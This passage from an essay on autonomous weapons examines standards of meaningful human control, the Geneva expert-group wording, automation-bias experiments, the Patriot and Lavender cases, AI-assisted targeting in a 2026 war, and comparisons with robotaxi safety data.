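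Only a use test can distinguish between using a weapon in a desert and using it in a market. It limits how commanders may use the weapons but does not prevent anyone from building and storing them, and the first proof of a violation may be that people have been killed. It also leaves decisions to the person with the least time to make them. An officer under fire may have two minutes to decide how long a drone should search, whereas an engineer can spend months considering whether it should recognise people.

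The target test's best feature is that it allows weapons to recognise people in order to spare them. A capability test that banned recognising people would also ban a missile that turns away when it detects a child, and the result of a purpose test would depend on what the makers said the missile was for. The ICRC's wording permits the missile because the child's presence cancels the attack rather than triggering it. Unfortunately, software that spares people may be almost identical to software that attacks them. Both contain the same detector, followed by one instruction to attack or to turn away, and a programmer can change that instruction in an afternoon.

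## Setting a standard of human control and checking it

A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would leave armies with many others, such as drones that search for tanks and guns that shoot down missiles. Nearly every government in the Geneva talks accepts that people must keep some control over these weapons. The governments disagree about what a person must know, when that person must decide, and whether they must be able to change their mind. Every position also depends on people using the control they are given, which they often don't do.

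### From a slogan to a standard

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews. In 2013 the British government said its weapons would always be under human control. The group asked what that meant, and called for meaningful human control over each individual attack.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They observed that almost nobody would accept a machine that uses force without any human control, or think it enough for a person to press a button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what will happen. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude the second case. Roff and Moyes wanted predictable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and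 the place, a chance to intervene in time, and someone accountable for the result.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China as consistently holding that autonomous weapons must stay under such control. Yet a 2022 Chinese working paper called these weapons unacceptable only if they had several features at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch, so a drone that its operator could switch off would not count as unacceptable.

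### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

The strictest standard would require a person to approve each attack. This would ban all autonomous weapons, because a weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous. Anyone who proposes this standard should say openly that it is a total ban, since it would also rule out most missile defence.

Approval can also mean different things. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), the roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished an officer who chooses among possible targets from one who sees a single target and only has to agree. He distrusted the second arrangement because people tend to accept what a machine recommends. He also rejected systems that give the officer a few seconds to veto an attack, because the attack goes ahead if the officer hesitates.

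Crews supervise many ship-defence guns and can veto what they do. This works when the supervisor has time to understand what is happening and is still paying attention. Devitt describes three situations in which it fails. Some countermeasures act faster than anyone can react. An undersea surveillance drone may do almost nothing for days, so its operator's mind wanders. And nobody can follow every drone in a swarm. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals, like those on a radar screen, missed noticeably more of them after half an hour. Devitt wants commanders to rehearse in simulations, which would therefore need to speed up slow operations as well as slow down fast ones.

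Limits set in advance can cover the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They reduce what can go wrong while nobody is watching. Suppose civilian vehicles pass along a road at random, three an hour on average. The chance that at least one appears during a search of t hours is 1 − e^(−3t), which is 39% for ten minutes and 86% for forty. The risk also grows with the number of attacks. If each attack has an independent 2% chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, a weapon that attacks fifty times has a 64% chance of making at least one such mistake.

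How well such limits work depends on how much the people setting them know about the area. For example, an officer who has never seen the road cannot know whether three or thirty civilian vehicles pass in an hour.

Delegates argued over these standards in Geneva in the last week of the expert group's talks. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore objected to a proposal that users must be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. The ICRC's delegate replied, in effect, that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This was the most useful formulation offered, because it would allow a ship's gun to fire by itself at missiles over empty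 sea but would not allow a weapon to spend a long time searching a busy road for targets.

### Reasons and understanding

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what control is before asking who should have it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they began with a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls what he does if he acts through a process that responds to reasons and that he has made his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to people and machines working together, and arrived at two conditions:

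- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and realises that others may rightly hold him responsible for them.

The drone that killed four surrendering soldiers as they left a wood fails the tracking condition. Its army wanted to spare men who surrendered, but the drone's behaviour did not change when men with slung rifles raised their hands. It probably also fails the tracing condition. The tester could have known that the trials had never included slung rifles, and the commander knew that the drone would lose its link over enemy infantry, but no one person knew both. If the tester had warned the commander and he had launched the drone anyway, its acts would have traced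 back to someone who understood them, but it would still have failed the tracking condition.

This account explains why human control doesn't always require a person at the controls, and why having one isn't enough. The button-presser fails the tracing condition because he does not understand what he is approving. A well-tested missile-defence gun can satisfy both conditions without anyone approving each shot.

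It is less helpful on whose reasons count. A drone might respond perfectly to the wishes of a commander who wants to terrorise a town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that his wishes are not relevant moral reasons, but then nobody can judge whether a weapon is under control without first deciding what is moral. A treaty could avoid this problem by using the reasons already in the law of war, such as surrender, wounds and the presence of civilians. Testers can vary these one at a time.

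### The wording in Geneva

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to ensure it through measures that included:

- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
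- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

The draft separately asked states to reduce automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It set no numerical limits, such as a maximum search time.

By the last session, the ICRC was urging states to keep the level of detail in these measures. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) made a similar appeal and asked that "human" continue to modify both "judgment" and "control". The word order had become a serious dispute. Israel argued that "human judgment and control", read as one concept, suggested that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel and Britain both supported In den Bosch's alternative, "control and human judgment". Britain's delegate said that human mechanisms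 were only one part of the controls an army needs.

The wording matters because, if "control" need not be human, a government could argue that a time limit the manufacturer wrote into the software is enough control for an attack. Greece accepted the new order because the text still made clear that people exercise the control. A speaker from Nottingham University wanted "human" restored, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. A drafter could settle the matter by saying that a technical limit counts only if a person has chosen or confirmed it for the specific attack.

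Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, since different situations call for different measures. The ICRC insisted that all of them were required, though the details would vary. It pointed out that they set no precise thresholds and reflected what armies already do. The draft of 3 September added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on the factors to consider when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka feared that these words could excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting, when supervision is hardest. Stop Killer Robots worried that states would pick and choose among the measures. Canada's point about variety is fair and justifies different limits for different weapons, but it does not justify letting states set no limits.

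The adopted report requires "control and human judgment", according to In den Bosch's summary in the United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts this requirement among the report's positive elements.

Turkey's reservation that the report does not require constant direct control is close to the ICRC's view. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate added that weapons may act autonomously within mission parameters a person has authorised, for instance to navigate or protect themselves. Self-protection could be a large exception, because an armed drone protecting itself may shoot at someone.

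Russia would let each state choose its own methods of control, but stresses that operators should be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* points out that Russia's fibre-optic drones, which jamming cannot cut off, give operators this ability. It also concludes that Russia's drone use in Ukraine has undermined compliance with the law. An operator with perfect control can still choose to kill a civilian, so a control standard can only supplement the rules on whom operators may attack.

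### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version was still current when the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) described American policy in May.

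The Pentagon's directive does not promise that a human will approve every attack, though people often read it that way. The American government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. It also said that this judgement concerns how, when, where and why soldiers use a weapon, and does not require manual control. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes some that no operator supervises, and it does not ban them. Certain new weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before soldiers receive them, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers.

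Some of the directive's technical requirements are quite demanding. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and testers must try it against an enemy who adapts. Much of this resembles the expert group's December draft. Washington and the treaty's supporters therefore differ less over practice than over law, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but could not rewrite a treaty.

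American delegates have resisted the expert group's wording on human control for years. In 2025 they called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term that the law of war does not require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. They preferred to spell out existing duties and specific measures for meeting them. In March 2026 they refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations rejected this as too weak. Good faith is a poor standard here because a person who merely presses a button may be entirely sincere.

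The choice of words can have practical consequences. Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its model Claude run fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Varella quotes the agreement's reported wording, which bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read strictly, this clause may forbid very little, because American officials deny that the law of war requires the standards of human control proposed in Geneva, and the directive refers to judgement rather than control.

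The best American argument is that no single threshold suits both a gun defending a ship and a drone over a city. This is a good reason to reject one fixed rule, but it does not rule out a treaty that sets different limits for different settings, as speed limits do. Some American military lawyers go further and regard the amount of human control as the wrong question, because the legal test is whether an attack complies with the law, however the attacker decided on it. Their argument would be persuasive if anyone could measure compliance, but there are no reliable error rates for machines. Until there are, requiring people to understand and limit each attack is a reasonable precaution.

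### Two attacks under four standards

In a hypothetical example, armoured vehicles have landed on a beach. A captain watches them for an hour and knows that no civilians have been in the area for weeks. She launches a drone that recognises this type of vehicle and limits it to two square kilometres of dunes and fifteen minutes. She knows from trials what causes the drone to make recognition errors. Jamming then cuts her link to the drone, which selects a vehicle and destroys it.

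In another city, software adds a man to a list of suspected fighters. An officer sees the man's name, a score and a point on a map, and approves a strike after twenty seconds. That night a pilot bombs the house.

| Standard | Drone in the dunes | Man on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Fails | Passes |
| A person supervises and can veto | Fails once the link is cut | Passes, though the pilot sees only a roof |
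| A person sets limits in advance | Passes | Does not apply, because the bomb does not search |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes, if the software spares crews who surrender | Fails, because the officer cannot tell what the score means |

A rule that requires only human approval would forbid the captain's attack and permit the officer's, although the captain knew far more about what she was doing. A better standard would depend on what the responsible person knew, how recently they had learned it, and what limits kept that knowledge valid until the strike. It would also cover software that recommends targets, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave out.

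### What people do with a machine's advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked participants to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, described as either more or less competent, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often these participants switched.

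People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also influenced people's answers. The experiment does not prove that a short course would make military operators more prone to over-reliance, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge rather than training them. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

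In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues made the stakes feel higher by showing more than 500 people, across two experiments, pictures of the destruction that drone strikes cause. Participants then had to identify targets from images shown for less than a second and decide whether to fire. A robot gave a random opinion on each choice. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The images were so brief that people had good reason to doubt themselves. An analyst with ten minutes of video would have more evidence to rely on, though one with twenty seconds might not.

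Adding a person can also worsen the results of a good machine. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Most of the tasks had nothing to do with war, but the finding weakens the assumption that a human check always reduces mistakes. It supports leaving missile tracking to computers and having people make the judgments they make well, such as whether a man is surrendering.

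### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile homing in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked a full communications link to the wider air-defence network. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen aboard.

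On 2 April the system misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as they were ready, and the pilot died. Unlike in the Tornado case, where people approved a mistake, the people involved did not realise they had given up the decision to fire.

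The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, but they had also killed friendly forces in two other engagements, so 18% of these eleven engagements were friendly fire. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Even a very low rate of false alarms could therefore produce as many false targets as real ones, so crews needed to be especially suspicious of the alarms they had learned to trust.

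Two incidents are not enough to establish how much automation bias contributed, since faulty identification equipment and poor communications also played a part. People with more control can also make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

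### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six intelligence officers, all anonymous, told him that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man. According to the sources, the system was right about 90% of the time in a check of several hundred names. They also said the army had at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

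If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, it wrongly included about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male would catch only the women wrongly listed. The lack of time was also partly a choice. Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in a month. An army with the resources to bomb thousands of buildings could surely have assigned 26 analysts to the task, though more time alone would not have made them sceptical.

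The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Nobody outside the military has seen the sample behind the 10% figure or knows how the checkers defined an error. Public records also don't show how many people died in strikes that began with the list. But several officers described the same practice, and the Lieber Institute's article, which is generally sympathetic to the American position, treats the figures as a serious challenge to that position. Flexible judgement can become a formality in a long war with thousands of machine-generated targets.

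Because officers approved the strikes, Lavender shows what a requirement for human approval can become when commanders mainly want speed.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single team deciding on 1,000 targets one after another in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each.

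That figure is a warning rather than a measurement, because the military doesn't examine targets in a single queue. The average time for each target is 86,400 × n ÷ T seconds, where n is the number of teams and T is the total number of targets they examine in a day. Twenty teams would have had about 29 minutes per target, or about 14 if they rejected half of what they examined. Planners may also have approved many of the targets weeks before the war. This is possible for fixed targets such as air bases, but the approval needs to be checked again before the strike.

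Parallel teams cannot correct an error they all share, so if twenty teams use the same out-of-date database, all of them will be wrong. A senior commander who must approve the most sensitive strikes may also remain a bottleneck, with only a few seconds to review each strike when the teams had 29 minutes.

An American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Varella notes that American forces kept using Claude during the war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if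 any, Claude had played in the strike.

The deaths are not in doubt, and the reports that the intelligence was old are plausible. But the public record does not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how long anyone looked at it, what the screen showed, or whether a warning reached the person who approved the strike. It is also unknown whether the strike would have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Their databases still listed the embassy at its old address, so later checks did not reveal the mistake. AI can make such an error more likely to go unnoticed by increasing the number of targets, but the remedy in both cases begins with finding out how old the information is.

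### What an inspector could check

An inspector cannot observe a person's judgement, but an army's computers can record much about the circumstances of a decision. **Time per decision** is the easiest to measure. The log should record when a reviewer opened a target's file, what he looked at and when he approved the strike. The inspector should look at the fastest decisions and the busiest hours, because an average can obscure them. A minimum time would help for planned strikes, although an officer can wait it out without reviewing the file. It makes no sense for missile defence, where the inspector should examine the limits someone set beforehand and how long that person had to consider them.

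**Information shown** is harder to judge from a log, so the army should save what was on the screen. The inspector can then see whether the reviewer had the original images or only a score, how old the images were, and whether the display marked nearby schools and hospitals. He should also check whether it showed any evidence that the target was wrong, which software designed to find targets may leave out. For an autonomous weapon, he should check what its user knew at launch about the area and the weapon's known failures.

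The design of the screen can encourage people to think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested this on 199 people making decisions about food with an AI's help. Making people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced their reliance on the AI's wrong answers more than explaining the advice did. People liked these designs less, and officers in a hurry probably would too. Deciding first also doesn't fully solve the problem, because Holbrook's participants did so and the robot still persuaded them to change their minds.

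The **rate of refusals** shows whether approval is more than a formality only when it is compared with the software's error rate, because a low refusal rate could also mean that the software is excellent. If an independent audit finds that 10% of the proposed targets are wrong and reviewers refuse only 2%, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. An army can also test reviewers by slipping false targets into the queue, with a block that stops anyone from attacking them, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports run a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage scans. If reviewers reject 45 out of 50 false targets, their true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. Reviewers may become more alert if they suspect a test, which is an advantage here. The inspector should also find out what happened to officers who refused often, because a reviewer who expects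 a reprimand will soon stop refusing.

The **power to abort** needs a practical test, because having a button on the console doesn't mean the operator can use it in time. During exercises, the inspector can order aborts at random moments and count how many attacks stop before impact. A drone that picks its target from 800 metres away and flies at 40 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. If the operator needs eight seconds to notice a mistake, seven to decide and one to send the order, he has four seconds to spare, or none if he is watching three drones. If jamming breaks the link on a third of flights, he can stop at most two-thirds of the attacks.

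The inspector also needs to know what the weapon does when the link fails. It may carry on, return, or crash itself somewhere harmless. Armies will often want it to carry on, because otherwise an enemy could defeat it by jamming the link. If the weapon is designed to carry on, the abort button should not count as control over the attack, and the limits on targets, area, time and number have to be strict enough without it.

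## Applying the same arguments to driverless cars

A driverless taxi that loses contact with its operator can stop at the kerb, whereas an army may want a drone in the same situation to continue its attack. Yet the taxi also makes decisions without a person's approval that could kill someone, and many people ride in driverless taxis without much thought. Fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

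If an argument against autonomous weapons would also forbid driverless cars, its supporters must oppose the cars as well, give up the argument or name a relevant difference. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks almost every argument fails this consistency check. He complains that philosophers treat a problem with cars as something to solve, but treat the same problem with weapons as a reason for a ban.

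The check persuades only people who are more confident that driverless cars are acceptable than that the argument is sound. Jordan, in *The Moral Argument(s) against Driverless Cars*, considers it proper to oppose the cars as long as they cause deaths and injuries. But a demand for no deaths would also rule out human drivers, who kill about a million people a year according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The better test is whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

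### What the robotaxi data show

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

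| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human rate, which is also an estimate, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

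The cars avoided the most injury crashes at junctions, where they had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. The proportional reduction was slightly larger for single-vehicle crashes, with 2 against 72. It was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169, which is unsurprising because a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the data do not show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. The data also exclude motorways and do not cover snow, which is rare in these cities. For injuries in general, Waymo adjusts for the roughly one-third of human crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so its cars probably look slightly less safe than they are.

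Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but its method has passed peer review. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96% (confidence interval 87–99%). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for insurance claims, from a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids.

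None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. One system's good record doesn't show that other systems are safe, or that the same system is safe in other conditions, and this must be at least as true of weapons.

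### 275 million miles without a death

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a dangerous car could go a long way without killing anyone. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report of 2016, calculated how far cars would have to go to prove themselves. American drivers at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car is just as deadly, its chance of killing nobody in n miles is

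(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ ≈ e^(−0.0000000109n)

This chance falls to 5% when n is ln 20 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover this distance. If one person dies along the way, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

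Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before the public used them. Waymo has got round this partly by carrying the public. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace, 275 million miles takes about sixteen months. Its total is close to 275 million, but it does not meet the condition of no deaths if deaths are counted regardless of fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change, although Waymo has updated its software many times, and applies a national death rate to cars that drive only in cities.

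The evidence on serious injuries is stronger than the evidence on deaths, because serious injuries happen often enough to measure their rate. That evidence is good enough for a reasonable person to accept these cars in these cities.

### Why nobody can do this for weapons

No army publishes a figure for its weapons comparable to the number of miles driven by driverless cars. An army could count launches, but one drone may search an empty field for five minutes while another searches a busy road for an hour. Hours of searching would be a better measure. The number of civilians, wounded soldiers and people surrendering whom the sensors detected would be better still, since each is someone the weapon could wrongly attack. Waymo has a milder version of this problem, and deals with it by giving more weight to crash rates in the parts of a city where its cars drive most.

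A count of accidents is of little use without the number of miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared news reports of incidents involving autonomous cars with the miles that companies drove in California. The number of incidents hardly changed over time, while incidents per mile tended to fall, although neither trend was statistically significant.

Deaths caused by autonomous weapons are also harder to count than those caused by driverless cars. American operators must report even minor robotaxi crashes to the federal road safety agency, and a person hurt in Phoenix goes to a hospital and can call a lawyer. Waymo can study the recording of every near miss. But the victims of a long-range drone usually lie behind enemy lines, and the drone's makers may never learn whom it killed.

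Even a perfect test record would lose value once an enemy had studied the weapon. A confidence interval based on the trials is reliable only if future conditions resemble them, and the enemy will try to make those conditions different. Suppose a drone mistakes lorries with a certain striped tarpaulin for missile launchers, and one civilian lorry in 1,000 on the test range has such a tarpaulin. An enemy who discovers this can hand out striped tarpaulins until one lorry in ten has one. The drone's error rate then rises a hundredfold, although its software has not changed.

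Guerrillas who dress as farmers clearly don't want soldiers and civilians to be easy to tell apart. Dombrovszki thinks everyone on a battlefield does, although he admits in a footnote that deception is normal there. His point about difficulty is better. A car must understand a policeman's hand signals, roadworks and drivers who break the rules, and this may be as hard as recognising a uniform. The Waymo data suggest that the optimists about driving were right, at least in some cities, but there wasn't good reason to believe them until somebody had counted the crashes.

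A few people do deliberately interfere with driverless cars. In 2023 activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Nobody was hurt, but no army would accept a weapon that was so easy to disable.

### How far a good safety record would reach

If the weapons did have such a record, it would be hard to apply the safety argument only to cars. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues that once driverless cars are safer and cost about the same, driving an ordinary car will become morally impermissible and governments may ban its sale. Robert Sparrow, a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, reached a similar conclusion with Mark Howard in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), which compares a human driver among safer machines to a drunk driver.

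By the same reasoning, an army whose machines would wrongfully kill fewer people than its soldiers would have a duty to use the machines. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine without judgement that does so 5% of the time. Hardly anyone would hesitate to choose a driverless taxi over a human driver if it were similarly safer. Someone who accepts the safer taxi but rejects the safer weapon needs a reason other than the number of victims.

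One possible reason is the standard of comparison. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver Waymo uses for comparison. The corresponding standard for a weapon would be a well-trained soldier who follows the rules, rather than the angry and frightened soldiers in Arkin's argument. But a good enough machine might still meet that standard.

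### When killing is the function

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser anticipated this problem. They objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, and they wanted an objection that would not apply to driverless cars. But a car cannot act for the right reasons either, and it may one day have to swerve towards one person or another. Dombrovszki reports that they gave two answers. First, people build driverless cars for a peaceful purpose, to make traffic safer, and deadly decisions are not part of a car's everyday work. Second, a car rarely makes such decisions, while a weapon makes them continually.

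Dombrovszki replies to the point about frequency that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of other people should count, and the difference between weapons and cars then becomes small. This misses the objection, because Purves and colleagues hold that killing even a lawful target requires the right reasons, so every killing by the weapon counts. Dombrovszki makes a stronger point when he asks how many deadly decisions are too many. Purves and colleagues give no number, and frequency alone could never explain why one such decision by a car is acceptable.

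He answers the point about purpose by saying that in a just war an autonomous weapon also has a good purpose, such as protecting civilians or ending the war sooner, and that in an unjust war no weapon is legitimate anyway. But this changes the subject from what the machine does to what its owner hopes to achieve. A collision is a failure of a driverless taxi even if the taxi company wants only money. Likewise, a weapon that a just defender launches to end the war sooner still works by destroying something.

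Because of that difference in function, improving a car's performance reduces deaths, while improving an anti-personnel weapon's performance kills more of the people it selects, and whether that is an improvement depends on whom it selects. A car's maker and the pedestrian in front of it both want to avoid a collision. A car can also brake when its software cannot reliably identify an object. Braking may cause a crash, but it usually makes a crash less serious. The equivalent for a weapon is holding fire, which may leave an enemy free to shoot.

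Function alone cannot justify a ban, because rifles are also made to kill. But it determines what regulators must decide. A city that licenses a robotaxi permits a small risk to everyone on the street, and a safety record is the evidence it needs to judge that risk. A state that permits a machine to select and kill people must also decide whether a machine may do that at all, which a safety record cannot settle. This difference supports a different rule for anti-personnel autonomous weapons than for driverless cars.

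For other weapons, the argument supports only a stricter standard of proof. A ship's gun that fires at missiles has failed at its task if it kills someone, just as a car that kills someone has. Sensible rules for it would resemble those for cars and include testing, limits on where it operates, and investigation of accidents. A drone that hunts tanks is an intermediate case, because its success will predictably kill the crew. Those deaths are normally lawful if the tank belongs to the enemy, so the main requirement is to prove that the drone can tell whether it does.

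Purves and colleagues do not insist on a sharp distinction between cars and weapons. If their objection also counted against cars, they would accept that, and would demand a high standard of any machine that makes life-and-death decisions. This is consistent, but it weakens the objection. They allow that much better results can outweigh it, and if 55 fewer serious crashes outweigh it for cars, then saving enough lives could outweigh it for weapons.

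### Cars and software that become weapons

A person can use a vehicle to kill deliberately, as a man did in Nice in 2016 when he drove a lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people. Stanford Magazine mentions the fear that hackers could do something similar with self-driving cars. Two researchers showed in 2015 that a car can be hacked remotely when they took control of a Jeep on an American motorway from miles away, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

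If a terrorist loads a driverless car with explosives and sends it to an address, he has chosen the target, so the car, like a cruise missile, is not an autonomous weapon. If he reprograms it to look for pedestrians and run them down, it is an anti-personnel autonomous weapon. A rule based on design alone would miss this car because nobody designed it as a weapon, which is another reason to prefer the ICRC's words "designed or used".

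Software for driverless cars is easier to adapt for military use than the cars themselves. Dombrovszki points out that an arms maker could buy such code and use it to automate infantry fighting vehicles without the programmers knowing. Blaming them would be unfair, so a drafter should place the duty on whoever connects the software to a weapon and sets its targets. The drafter might also add a duty for suppliers who know of that use, since they can refuse the sale.

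Dombrovszki also argues that the risk of hacking is not a special objection to autonomous weapons, because hackers could also attack cars or whole cities' traffic systems, and few people would ban those. Driverless cars do share this risk, and a hacked fleet of taxis might well kill more people than one hacked drone. He also assumes that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones and so would probably not endanger civilians, but armies fight in towns, and drones in Ukraine fly over inhabited areas to reach their targets.

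### Crash dilemmas and target profiles

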